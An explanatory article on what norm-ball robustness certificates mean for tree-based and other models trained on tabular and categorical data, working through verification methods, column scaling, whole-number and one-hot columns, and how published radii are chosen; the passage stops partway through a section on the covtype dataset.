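# What norm-ball robustness certificates mean for tabular and categorical data

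## What a norm-ball certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same answer for every input in a stated region around one input. Researchers developed the idea mainly for image recognition, in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. But banks, hospitals and security teams run many of their models on tables, with one row per borrower, patient or program and one column per recorded fact. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on such models and lists credit scoring, fraud detection, phishing and intrusion detection among the applications at risk.

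A classifier is a function f that takes a row x of d numbers and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse". A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one per column, so that x + δ is the altered row. A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single column, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many columns changed, by whatever amount. The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all rows within distance ε of x. The L-infinity ball is a box, because every column can change by up to ε in either direction at the same time. Most work on tree models uses the L-infinity norm.

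The minimal adversarial perturbation, written r*, is the size of the smallest change that gives the row a different label:

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

A certificate at radius ε is a proof that r* is larger than ε, and a verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. An exact (or "complete") verifier finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise returns a counterexample, an actual row inside the ball with another label. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on r*, which is usually much faster, but the bound may be loose. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, their survey of methods for neural networks, that a "not verified" result from an incomplete verifier means either that the row is fragile or that the bound is too weak to show that it isn't. Attack programs can give an upper bound, since a successful attack shows that r* is no larger than the change it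 used, but a failed attack proves nothing. Probabilistic certificates hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Most come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and derives a radius from how often each label is predicted.

A model's certified accuracy is the share of test rows that it classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies at a given radius. Suppose a credit model classifies 900 of 1,000 test rows correctly and a verifier certifies 700 of those at radius 0.05. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 70%. If the verifier is incomplete, this is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, because some of the other 200 correctly classified rows may also be robust.

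Certified accuracy requires the label to be correct because a certificate alone guarantees only stability. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) notes that a classifier which always returns the same class is stable against every attacker and useless. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, adds that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. An input that an attacker has already altered can therefore be certified too. For example, a loan applicant who inflated her income before the row reached the model can get a valid certificate centred on the inflated figure. This does little harm on a test set, where the labels are known and certified accuracy discards wrong predictions, but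 in use nobody has the true label to check against.

### Why small balls, and what a table lacks

The small norm ball comes from work on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier therefore has no good reason to respond when no pixel changes by more than that. A viewer cannot see such a change either, and the photograph still shows the same thing. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe the norms in this literature as proxies for human perception.

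Little of this applies to tabular data. Pixels share a unit, while a credit table has income in euros next to a number of loans. People also can't judge by eye whether two rows are nearly the same. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) write that table values "lack perceptual structure" and that a small modification can break a domain rule and still be hard for an analyst to notice. Changing one cell can also make a row describe a different situation. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one column has changed, an L0 distance of 1, but the refusal that follows is probably right.

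The part of the image argument about precision still applies to tabular data. A blood-pressure cuff has a known error and a rounded salary stands for a range of salaries, so it is reasonable to want a model's answer to stay the same within those ranges. The radius for each column then has to come from the instrument's error or the rounding rule, but studies usually don't choose it that way. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) uses an L-infinity budget of 0.05 for models of the kind that handle credit and fraud, and justifies the figure by its consistency with earlier tabular work.

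Small changes also cause errors differently in images and tables. Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed adversarial images to the accumulation of many small changes. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large one. A credit table may have only twenty columns, so much less accumulates. But the most popular models for tables are built from decision trees, where a small change to a single column can change the prediction if its value is close to a threshold.

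### The box method for one tree

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one column with a fixed threshold and sends the row left or right, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted label. The tree's output is therefore a step function that changes only at thresholds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that verification methods for neural networks do not work on such functions, so trees need their own.

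*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short, exact method for a single tree. The rows that reach a given leaf fill a box, with one interval per column. At the root every interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, and each test on the way down shortens the interval of the column it uses. The distance from x to a box is computed column by column. If the value of x lies in the leaf's interval, that column needs no change; otherwise it must change by the gap to the nearer end. The L-infinity distance to the leaf is the largest of these gaps, and r* is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different label. With n nodes and d columns, the running time grows as n times d, or as n alone if the distances are computed during the descent.

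For example, a decision tree for loans might use two columns, income and existing loans, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The tree refuses applicants whose income is at most 0.35. Otherwise, it approves those whose existing loans are at most 0.5 and refuses the rest. An applicant with income 0.40 and loans 0.25 reaches the approving leaf.

| Leaf | Income | Existing loans | Label | Change needed (income, loans) | L-infinity distance |
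|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.35 | any | refuse | 0.05, 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | above 0.35 | at most 0.5 | approve | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | above 0.35 | above 0.5 | refuse | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 |

The nearer refusing leaf is 0.05 away, so r* is 0.05. Strictly, the distance to leaf 3 is slightly more than 0.25, because that leaf begins just above 0.5. A certificate at radius 0.04 holds, and it covers every combination of income between 0.36 and 0.44 with loans between 0.21 and 0.29. There is no certificate at radius 0.05, the budget in the financial study above, because the ball then includes the row (0.35, 0.25), which the tree refuses. An exact verifier returns that row.

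For this applicant the choice among L1, L2 and L-infinity makes no difference, since the smallest change that leads to a refusal alters only one column. The choice does matter for a second applicant, with income 0.30 and loans 0.60. The tree's output for him is a refusal, and the only approving leaf requires income to rise by 0.05 and loans to fall by 0.10. The distance to that leaf is 0.10 under L-infinity, about 0.11 under L2, 0.15 under L1 and 2 under L0, so a radius is incomplete without its norm.

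### Why many trees are harder

In practice, lenders and malware analysts seldom rely on one tree. They use tree ensembles, either random forests, which average many trees or let them vote, or gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small corrections. Verifying each tree separately is not enough, because the trees interact. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that vote, a single column with the value 11, and an attacker who can shift it by 2. The first tree errs if the value is 10 or below, the second errs if it is above 12, and the attacker cannot make the third err. The vote is safe even though two of the trees are fragile, because no single value makes both of them err. A sound check therefore has to work out which leaves of different trees the same row can reach. Chen and colleagues show that a row in the ball can reach a given set of leaves, one from each tree,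 exactly when every pair of the leaves' boxes overlaps (boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point) and the shared region touches the ball. The verifier must then search these combinations for one whose total gives another label. With K trees of n leaves each, there may be as many as n to the power K combinations.

No known shortcut avoids this in general. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the model, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Their proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, into an ensemble with one small tree per condition. Each tree outputs 1 if the row meets its condition and a large negative number if it does not,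 so the total is positive only if the row meets every condition. The proof doesn't use distance, so the result holds for any norm. Some restricted models are easier to check. For ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test each, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, give an exact L-infinity check that takes little longer than sorting the thresholds, because under that norm the worst change to each column can be found independently of the others. Wang and colleagues show that checking the same ensembles is NP-complete under L1 or L2, where the columns share one limit on total change. Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles in which thresholds on the same column in different trees are more than twice the radius apart. This rules out the interaction in their three-tree example and makes verification fast,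 at the loss of some accuracy on unaltered data.

How much of this matters in practice depends on the model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that exact verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds on its test sets. It took roughly ten times longer for random forests than for boosted trees, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Chen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary boosted trees show more clearly how the choice of program affects the reported radius. The researchers scaled all columns to between 0 and 1 and averaged over 500 rows, or 50 where the exact method was too slow.

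| Dataset | Smallest change found by an attack | Exact r* | Lower bound from the incomplete verifier | Time per row, exact | Time per row, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| HIGGS (50 rows for the exact figure) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |

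The incomplete verifier's radius is between 1% and about a third smaller than the true radius here, which seems acceptable for a 3,000-fold speed-up on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. The attack results are more worrying. On webspam, the attack needed an average change of 0.027 when 0.00076 would have been enough, so a team that tested its model only by attacking it would have overestimated its margin by a factor of about 35. Avoiding such overestimates is the main reason to use certificates, for tables as much as for images.

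### The certified set and the realistic set

The numbers so far are all distances, but the table's owner cares about events such as a typing error, a lost job or a forged payslip. The perturbation set B contains the altered rows that a certificate covers, and the realistic set S contains the altered rows that could arise from x. A norm ball is one possible B. The certificate establishes that the label is constant on B, so it covers every realistic change only if S lies inside B.

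The two sets can differ in two ways, with different consequences. Rows in B but not in S do no harm while the certificate holds. When it fails, however, the verifier's counterexample may be a row that could never occur, such as a record with two and a half existing loans, and the failure is then a false alarm. The certificate does not cover rows in S but not in B. The model may or may not handle these rows correctly, so someone who reads "certified" as "safe" has false assurance. Cullen and colleagues worry about this reader, who trusts the guarantee and sees no need for any other protection.

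Both problems can arise at once for the loan applicant at (0.40, 0.25), and then no single radius gives a sensible answer. Suppose the lender checks income against payslips, so the recorded figure is never off by more than 0.01, but takes loans from a credit register that sometimes misses one, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.55. The certificate at radius 0.04 is valid, but the realistic row (0.40, 0.55), which the tree refuses, lies far outside the ball. At radius 0.05 the certificate fails because the ball includes an income of 0.35, which the payslips rule out. A radius of 0.30 would cover all of S, but the certificate would fail for the same irrelevant reason.

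The problem comes from the norm ball, not the leaf boxes. Chen and colleagues point out that their algorithms accept any box in place of the ball, with a different width for each column. With income from 0.39 to 0.41 and loans from 0.25 to 0.55, the box touches leaf 3, and the method now correctly reports that a realistic change alters the decision. If the register could miss at most 0.20, the loan range would end at 0.45 and the certificate would hold. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the widths are harder to know, and the set of realistic changes may not be a box when columns are categorical or obey joint rules.

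What belongs in S depends on where the change comes from. Measurement error is the easiest case, because the row is wrong but the borrower is the same, so the label should not change. Andriushchenko and Hein ask for boosting methods robust to "worst-case measurement error or adversarial changes", though their method assumes continuous columns scaled to between 0 and 1. The error has usually happened before the model sees the row, so the true row must lie in the ball around the recorded one. A ball centered on the recorded row is a good fit only if the error is as likely to be large in one direction as in the other, and a register that misses loans errs in one direction.

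A borrower's row can also change honestly, when she takes a new job, pays off a loan, or loses her income. These changes are realistic, so they are in S, but some of them should change the decision, as in the employment example above. A certificate that covered the move from employed to unemployed would prove that this move doesn't affect the model's decision. More coverage is therefore not always better, and a specification has to separate the honest changes that should alter the decision from those that should not.

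Most of the literature considers changes that come from manipulation. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who gets a payment past a detector by making it 101 euros instead of 100, which is a small change in any norm. But a manipulator need not stay close to an honest starting point. Gilmer and colleagues describe some attackers who may submit anything that looks genuine to a human, and others who may submit anything that carries a required payload, such as malware that still has to run. Someone who invents an entire loan application has no original row to stay near. The set S then contains every application that would pass the lender's checks, and a ball of radius 0.05 around any row covers almost none of it.

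## Translating a radius into each column's own units

The loan columns in the last example ran from 0 to 1, as do the columns in many published experiments. Researchers get this range by min-max scaling, which subtracts a column's smallest value from every entry and divides the result by the column's range R (the largest value minus the smallest). A radius of ε on the scaled table therefore corresponds to ε × R in the column's own units, and the first step in reading a certificate is to calculate this for every column. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000 euros, a radius of 0.05 means 5,000 euros. If the number of existing loans runs from 0 to 10, the same radius means half a loan.

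Of the datasets that Chen and colleagues verified, breast-cancer and diabetes are small enough to work through by hand. The models date from 2019 and are tiny (four boosted trees for breast cancer, twenty for diabetes), so their radii don't indicate what a current model withstands. The researchers trained each model once in the ordinary way and once with a robust method, which chooses each split by how well it performs under the worst permitted change. The robust method raised the average r* from 0.210 to 0.400 on breast cancer and from 0.049 to 0.112 on diabetes. The robust models also classified about two more patients correctly in each test set. Those test sets hold only 137 and 154 patients, so the averages probably rest on fewer than the 500 rows the researchers used for larger datasets. An average also doesn't certify any individual patient, and one whose glucose is close to a split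 can have a radius far below the ordinary diabetes model's average of 0.049.

The diabetes data describe 768 women of Pima heritage, all at least 21 years old. SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, lists the range of each column in its copy of the data, so converting the radius into each column's units takes only multiplication.

| Column | Range in the data | Change at radius 0.049 (standard model) | Change at radius 0.112 (robust model) |
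|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 0 to 199 | 9.8 | 22.3 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 0 to 122 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| Insulin (mu U/ml) | 0 to 846 | 41.5 | 94.8 |
| Body-mass index | 0 to 67.1 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Age (years) | 21 to 81 | 2.9 | 6.7 |

A ball of radius 0.049 contains no other possible number of pregnancies, because that radius corresponds to less than one pregnancy. The same radius allows body-mass index to change by 3.3 points, which is 8.4 kg for a woman 1.60 m tall and more than the error of any clinic's scales. The ball allows all the columns to change at once, so a certificate at 0.049 covers a woman who is 8 kg heavier and two years older than her record shows, with a glucose reading 9 points higher, but it doesn't cover one who has had one more pregnancy.

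### What stretches a range

The number to multiply a radius by depends on how the data was prepared, so two papers can report the same radius on the same dataset but certify different amounts of real change. LIBSVM, a software library whose website distributes both of these datasets, scales the columns in most of its files to run either from 0 to 1 or from -1 to 1. The second scale is twice as wide, so a given radius allows half as much real change. Other studies divide each column by its standard deviation. The description of the diabetes data on OpenML, another public repository, gives a standard deviation of 32.0 for glucose. A radius of 0.049 would then mean 1.6 mg/dL, about a sixth of the figure in the table above.

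Even with the same scaling method, one unusual row can change what a radius means. If incomes in the loan table run from 0 to 100,000 euros and an applicant with 2 million euros is added, the range becomes twenty times wider. A radius of 0.05 then allows a change of 100,000 euros instead of 5,000, which is as much as the whole previous range. Even if the trees stay the same, a split 5,000 euros from someone's income is now 0.0025 away instead of 0.05. The outlier therefore makes a fixed radius harder to certify and lowers the model's measured r*, though its margin in euros is unchanged. The insulin column shows some of this effect in real data. Its highest value, 846, is more than six standard deviations above the mean of 79.8, and a radius of 0.049 allows a change of 41 units, more than half the mean. If the highest value were 423, the same radius would allow 21 units.

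Codes for missing values do similar damage at the low end of a column's range. OpenML describes the diabetes data as having no missing values, but the R Project, in the documentation for its own copy, calls a blood pressure or body-mass index of 0 physically impossible and offers a corrected version that treats such zeros as missing. The zeros stretch the ranges in the table. If the lowest genuine body-mass index is about 18, the real range is 49 points instead of 67, and a radius of 0.049 means 2.4 points instead of 3.3. A split 3.3 points away from a patient is at distance 0.049 on the stretched scale and 0.067 on the clean one.

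Coding missing values as 0 causes a larger problem than the stretched range. For a woman whose missing body-mass index is recorded as 0, the ball at radius 0.049 runs from -3.3 to 3.3, so the certificate for her row, even if valid, covers none of the values she could actually have. If her true value is 18 or more, it is at least 0.27 away in scaled units. A row that contains a missing-value code should get a certificate only if the interval spans all plausible values for that column.

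Storing data in LIBSVM format can turn real zeros into missing values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain in the documentation for *RobustTrees*, their robust training code, that LIBSVM files normally leave out zeros and that XGBoost, the boosting library they built on, treats absent entries as missing and handles them specially. Min-max scaling turns the smallest value in each column into 0, so a column minimum, such as an age of 21 or a tumour score of 1, can reach the model as missing. Its distance to a split is then no longer well defined, because a tiny change turns a missing entry into a number. The researchers advise writing the zeros back into the file or, failing that, not letting an attack change missing features.

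### Whole-number columns and half-steps

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) lists nine measurements of a tissue sample, such as clump thickness, each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The range is 9, so one step is 1/9, or about 0.111, after scaling. A ball with a smaller radius contains no other valid row. A certificate with the radius of 0.05 that the financial study in the previous section used would therefore cover no change a pathologist could record.

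A larger radius adds valid rows only when it reaches another whole step. The standard model's radius of 0.210 is 1.89 steps, so each score can move by one. For a patient with no score at either end of the scale, the ball contains 3⁹, or 19,683, valid rows, including her own. A radius of 0.12 covers the same rows. The robust model's radius of 0.400 is 3.6 steps, so each score can move by three, and the ball contains about 40 million valid rows for a patient whose scores are all between 4 and 7. For whole-number data, stating the certificate in steps ("every score may be wrong by one") is clearer than quoting 0.210.

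The models probably also use a column that isn't a measurement. LIBSVM and Chen and colleagues both give the dataset 10 features, but the UCI repository lists nine and marks the sample's code number as an identifier. LIBSVM's extra feature is the sample number, which is the first column in mldata's *breast-cancer* (2010), a public copy of the LIBSVM file. SCI2S's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) data set* leaves that column out and has nine features. If a tree in Chen and colleagues' models splits on the sample number, the verifier may change a patient's predicted label by changing that number. For a fixed model, allowing this change can lower r* but never raise it, because an extra permitted change can't move the nearest counterexample farther away. The paper doesn't list the splits, so it is unclear how much this lowered the published averages. It is better to train without an identifier,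 or at least to hold it fixed during certification.

The verifier treats scores as continuous, so its certificates are sound but understate the model's robustness on whole-number data. Take a patient whose score is 3 and a tree that splits at 3.5. The verifier moves the score to just above 3.5 and reports a distance of 0.5/9, or 0.056. The nearest valid row on the other side has a score of 4 and is 0.111 away. At a radius of 0.08 the certificate fails, even though the ball contains no valid row except the patient's own. If every split in the standard breast-cancer model lay halfway between neighbouring scores, and none used the sample number, its average of 0.210 would correspond to 0.266 when measured to the nearest valid row.

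By the same arithmetic, if every split lies halfway between two scores, every row is certified at any radius below 0.056, however badly the model was trained. The model's certified accuracy at these radii equals its ordinary accuracy, which a reader who does not convert the radius may mistake for a sign of robustness.

The size of the effect depends on where the tree library puts its splits. If the training data contain the scores 3 and 4, and the rule sends a row left when its score is at most the threshold, then any threshold from 3 up to just below 4 separates them equally well. With a threshold of 3.5, both patients are 0.056 from the split. With a threshold of 3, the patient who scored 4 is the full 0.111 away, and the patient who scored 3 has practically no margin, because the smallest increase sends her to the right. The two distances always add up to one step, so a library can shift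 margin from one patient to another without changing any prediction on valid rows. A difference in reported radii between two libraries may therefore come entirely from where they place their splits. A midpoint split can also fall on a whole number. If the training data contain 3 and 5 but no 4, the midpoint is 4, and a later patient who scores exactly 4 has a radius of about zero.

Reading the thresholds from the saved model, as the attack program in RobustTrees does, settles the question for a particular system. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that the saved file keeps about eight digits, and two thresholds can be too close together for that precision to distinguish. The program therefore sometimes finds a counterexample so close to a threshold that XGBoost's own prediction function does not misclassify it, and the researchers had to write a separate prediction function to check such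 cases.

Rounding the thresholds in whole-number columns removes the half-step effect. In a rule of the form "at most t", t rounds down to a whole number, so 3.5 becomes 3. In a rule of the form "less than t", it rounds up. Every valid row still takes the same path through the tree. If the interval being checked also begins and ends on whole numbers, such as 2 to 4 for a score of 3 that may be wrong by one, then any leaf it reaches contains a valid score within the interval. If all the columns are whole numbers, the same holds for any combination of leaves across the trees, so an exact verifier raises no false alarms from fractional values.

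### A width for each column

Most of these problems come from using one number for all columns. The solution is a box with a separate width for each column, like the one around the loan applicant in the previous section. This adds no computation, because Chen and colleagues' method uses the norm ball only at the start, when the verifier discards every leaf that the ball does not touch. Using a different box changes only that test.

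Some programs, such as RobustTrees, accept only a single radius and apply it to every column. To give columns different widths, the user can divide each column by its width before training, or divide the column and the model's thresholds together afterwards, and then set the radius to 1. This works when the widths are symmetric and above zero. A column that must stay fixed has a width of zero, so it needs a true box, with separate bounds for each column.

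Laboratory error is the case that fits a box best. Each instrument has its own error, and an error in the glucose reading doesn't limit the error in the scales, so all the instruments can reach their maximum error at once. An L1 or L2 ball would impose a limit on their combined error that has no counterpart in the clinic.

Suppose a laboratory guarantees its glucose readings to within 8% of the true value, and a woman's reading is 150. Her true value is between 138.9 and 163.0. This interval is not quite symmetric around 150 because the tolerance is a percentage of the true value, not the reading. Her body-mass index, computed as weight divided by height squared, is 32. If she is 1.60 m tall, and the clinic measures weight to within half a kilogram and height to within a centimetre, the index is accurate to within about 0.6. Her age and number of pregnancies are on file, so their intervals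 can keep a width of zero.

| Column | Box from measurement error | Ball at radius 0.049 | Smallest ball that covers the box (radius 0.066) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | -11.1 to +13.0 | ±9.8 | ±13.0 |
| Body-mass index | ±0.6 | ±3.3 | ±4.4 |
| Age | 0 | ±2.9 | ±3.9 |
| Pregnancies | 0 | ±0.83 | ±1.1 |

The ball at 0.049 is too narrow for glucose and more than five times too wide for body-mass index. Covering the glucose error requires a radius of 0.066, and at that radius the ball also includes one more pregnancy and an 11 kg change in weight. A ball covers a box of measurement errors only if its radius is at least as large as the largest ratio of error to range in any column. To check a certificate issued by someone else, a reader can compare that ratio, calculated from the known errors, with the certified radius. If the radius is smaller, the certificate misses some possible measurement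 errors.

A fixed width would be wrong for glucose even in a box. An 8% error is larger in mg/dL for a high reading than for a low one, so the ball's 9.8 mg/dL covers the error for readings up to about 112 and misses part of it above that. The average reading in the data is 120.9. The width therefore has to depend on the row, which the tree method allows because it checks each row separately. The tolerance should come from the laboratory's own quality rules. If those rules require only 95% of readings to fall within 8%, the certificate does not cover the remaining 5%.

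Boxes also help with diagnosis. Chen and colleagues let one column vary over its whole range while the others stay fixed. If the prediction never changes, that column alone cannot alter the decision for this row. They tried a version of this on images of digits, looking for the largest harmless change to each pixel. The result is arguably more useful on a table, where a lender or doctor can read, for example, that glucose alone would have to rise by 14 to change the prediction. These single-column margins can't be combined into a joint certificate, since two changes that are harmless separately can still flip the label together.

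### Where published radii come from

Few papers base their radius on a measuring instrument or a rounding rule. Chen and colleagues trained their robust diabetes model against a radius of 0.2, which is 13 points of body-mass index, or 34 kg for a woman 1.60 m tall. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* says that, as far as its authors know, researchers have chosen radii arbitrarily for each dataset, and it proposes an algorithm for choosing them.

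The algorithm first trains an ordinary random forest. It then guesses a radius, runs an exact check on the test rows and computes the share of the forest's accuracy that an attacker can destroy:

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at radius ε) / (ordinary accuracy).

It adjusts the guess until η is about 10%. This target is meant to make the attack damaging but still small enough to escape detection. The resulting radii differ greatly between datasets. The last column below comes from the paper's later training experiment, in which the researchers tuned new random forests and measured them at the same radii.

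| Dataset | Chosen radius | Forest's ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 10% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1% |
| Card fraud | 0.000152 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 87% |

The target was 10%, but the new forests lost anywhere from 1% to 87%. The researchers tuned these forests for robustness as well as accuracy, which could account for the small losses. The loss on the fraud dataset was above the target, and deeper trees may be responsible, since the paper finds that the estimated radius tends to shrink as trees get deeper on this dataset and two others. A radius fitted to one forest did not carry over to another forest on the same data.

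Some of these radii are also very small in a column's own units. If the Adult columns run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0033 reaches a neighbouring value in a whole-number column only if that column has more than 300 steps. Ages in years have fewer steps than that, so a certificate at that radius does not cover even a one-year error in age.

Choosing the radius from what the model withstands is not circular, or not harmfully so, when the goal is to compare training methods. A benchmark needs a radius at which an ordinary model loses accuracy and a better one might lose less, and the search finds one without anyone picking it by eye. But the procedure is circular as evidence that a system is safe. The ordinary forest keeps about 90% of its accuracy at the chosen radius because the algorithm searched for the radius where that happens. The more fragile the forests on a dataset are, the smaller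 the radius and the easier the test. The fraud data got the smallest radius of the six datasets because its forest was the easiest to fool, even though the depth of the trees has no bearing on how small a forged or mistyped amount can be.

Someone who knows the data therefore has to set the width for each column before the verifier runs. They can base the widths on instrument errors, rounding rules or, where the person described by the row has something to gain, how much money or effort a change would take. The model's margin is still worth reporting, as the largest factor k by which every width can be multiplied before the label changes. A patient with k = 3 keeps the same diagnosis even if every column is off by three times its known error at once. A patient with k = 0.5 could get a different diagnosis from errors about half the size her laboratory tolerates. Fractional errors have no meaning,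 however, in a column that holds only 0 and 1, where a value either flips or stays the same.

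## What a norm ball does to categorical columns

A category such as "retired" has no unit, so there is no range to multiply a radius by. Models mostly compute with numbers, so whoever prepares the table chooses an encoding, a rule that turns each category into one or more numbers. The encoding determines how far apart two categories are, and therefore which rows the ball contains. Some researchers avoid the problem by holding categories fixed. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* turns categories into numbers and then blocks the attack from changing those it treats as immutable. That is reasonable for country of birth, but if a column that can change, such as employment status, were held fixed, the robustness figure would not cover any change to it.

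### One-hot columns

One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with one 0/1 column per category, exactly one of which is 1. Suppose a lender records employment as employed, self-employed, unemployed, retired or student. An employed applicant's five columns hold (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a retired applicant's hold (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Switching from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1 under L-infinity, 1.41 under L2 and 2 under L1. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 around an applicant's encoding therefore contains no other valid category.

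A tree's certificate can cover points outside the ball, because the tree only tests which side of a threshold a value falls on. If the threshold for a 0/1 column is 0.5, the tree treats 0.51 the same as 1. The certificate therefore covers a change from 0 to 1 once its radius is large enough for the column to cross 0.5.

| Norm | Distance of a real switch | Radius at which one column can cross 0.5 | Radius at which a real switch becomes reachable for the tree |
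|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| L1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a radius below 0.5, no category changes, whatever the norm. (At exactly 0.5, if the tree sends values of at most 0.5 left, the current category can switch off but no other can switch on.) Just above 0.5, an L-infinity ball lets all five columns flip independently. That gives 2⁵, or 32, patterns of zeros and ones. Only 5 are valid, and the other 27 describe applicants with no employment status or with several at once. Under L2, impossible rows become reachable before any other valid category does. Between 0.5 and 0.71, the tree can reach five new patterns, each with one flipped column, and all five are impossible.

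A certificate at an L-infinity radius above 0.5 is still valid, and it covers every real switch because the ball reaches all 32 patterns of a five-category column, including the 4 other valid ones. But a verifier can raise false alarms at that radius. Suppose three trees vote on a loan, and two columns record whether the application is "sole" or "joint". The first tree refuses if "sole" is at most 0.5, the second refuses if "joint" is at most 0.5, and the third always approves. Both kinds of application get two approvals out of three, so a switch never changes the outcome. At radius 0.6, however, an exact verifier starting from a sole application finds a row with 0.4 for "sole" and 0 for "joint". The first two trees both refuse this row because they treat it as neither sole nor joint, although a real application must be one or the other.

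Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, describe the same problem with two trees and two one-hot columns, "white" and "black". They trace the verifier's alarm to the impossible row (0, 0), where the two trees disagree. But both trees also change their label when a real row switches from white to black, so the alarm happens to be right. Their remedy is to force the one-hot columns for each categorical feature to sum to 1. A later section covers this along with other ways of excluding impossible rows.

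The larger obstacle to a radius above 0.5 is the numeric columns. With min-max scaling, every number may then move by half its range while the categories change, so an income on a scale from 0 to 100,000 euros may shift by 50,000, and few models withstand that. Across the nine datasets on which Chen and colleagues measured boosted trees, the highest average r* was 0.400, for the robust breast-cancer model. One L-infinity radius can't be small enough for income and large enough for employment, but a box can have a different width for each column, such as 1 for the employment columns and a few hundredths for income.

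All of this assumes a threshold of 0.5. Any threshold from 0 up to just below 1 separates the zeros from the ones equally well, but the library's choice changes the margin, as it did with the tumour scores. If the rule is "at most 0 goes left", the smallest increase turns an absent category on, while the present one stays on until the radius reaches 1. At a radius of 0.05, perturbing the applicant above can then produce 16 employment patterns in the tree, and only her own is valid.

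Neural networks usually respond to fractional values too, so a certificate at a small radius can fail because of rows that no applicant could have, or hold even though a change of category would flip the decision. The simplest network is a weighted sum, which here approves an applicant when the score is above 0. In one model, the score is 1.5 minus the sum of the five employment columns. Every valid row contains a single 1 in those columns, so every applicant scores 0.5 and employment makes no difference. But at radius 0.3 the ball contains the row (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which scores −0.7, so the certificate fails. In another model, the score is 0.5 minus the "unemployed" column. For an employed applicant, the lowest-scoring row in the same ball has 0.3 in that column and scores 0.2, so the certificate holds. If she loses her job, however, she scores −0.5 and the model refuses her.

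Attack programs use the same distances. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) observes that switching a one-hot category moves the input a large, fixed L2 distance, while a much smaller numeric change can fool the same model. Minimising L2 distance therefore favours attacks that leave categories unchanged, so a team that runs only such attacks learns little about how the model responds to category changes.

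### A dataset that is mostly categories

A small radius can leave most of the columns fixed in covtype, another of the nine datasets that Chen and colleagues verified. UCI's *Forest CoverType* (1998) describes 581,012 cells of land, each 30 by 30 metres, and the task is to predict which of seven kinds of forest grows in each. Its 12 measures take up 54 columns: 10 numeric ones, 4 for the wilderness area and 40 for the soil type. The 44 wilderness and soil columns, 81% of the total, hold only 0 or 1.

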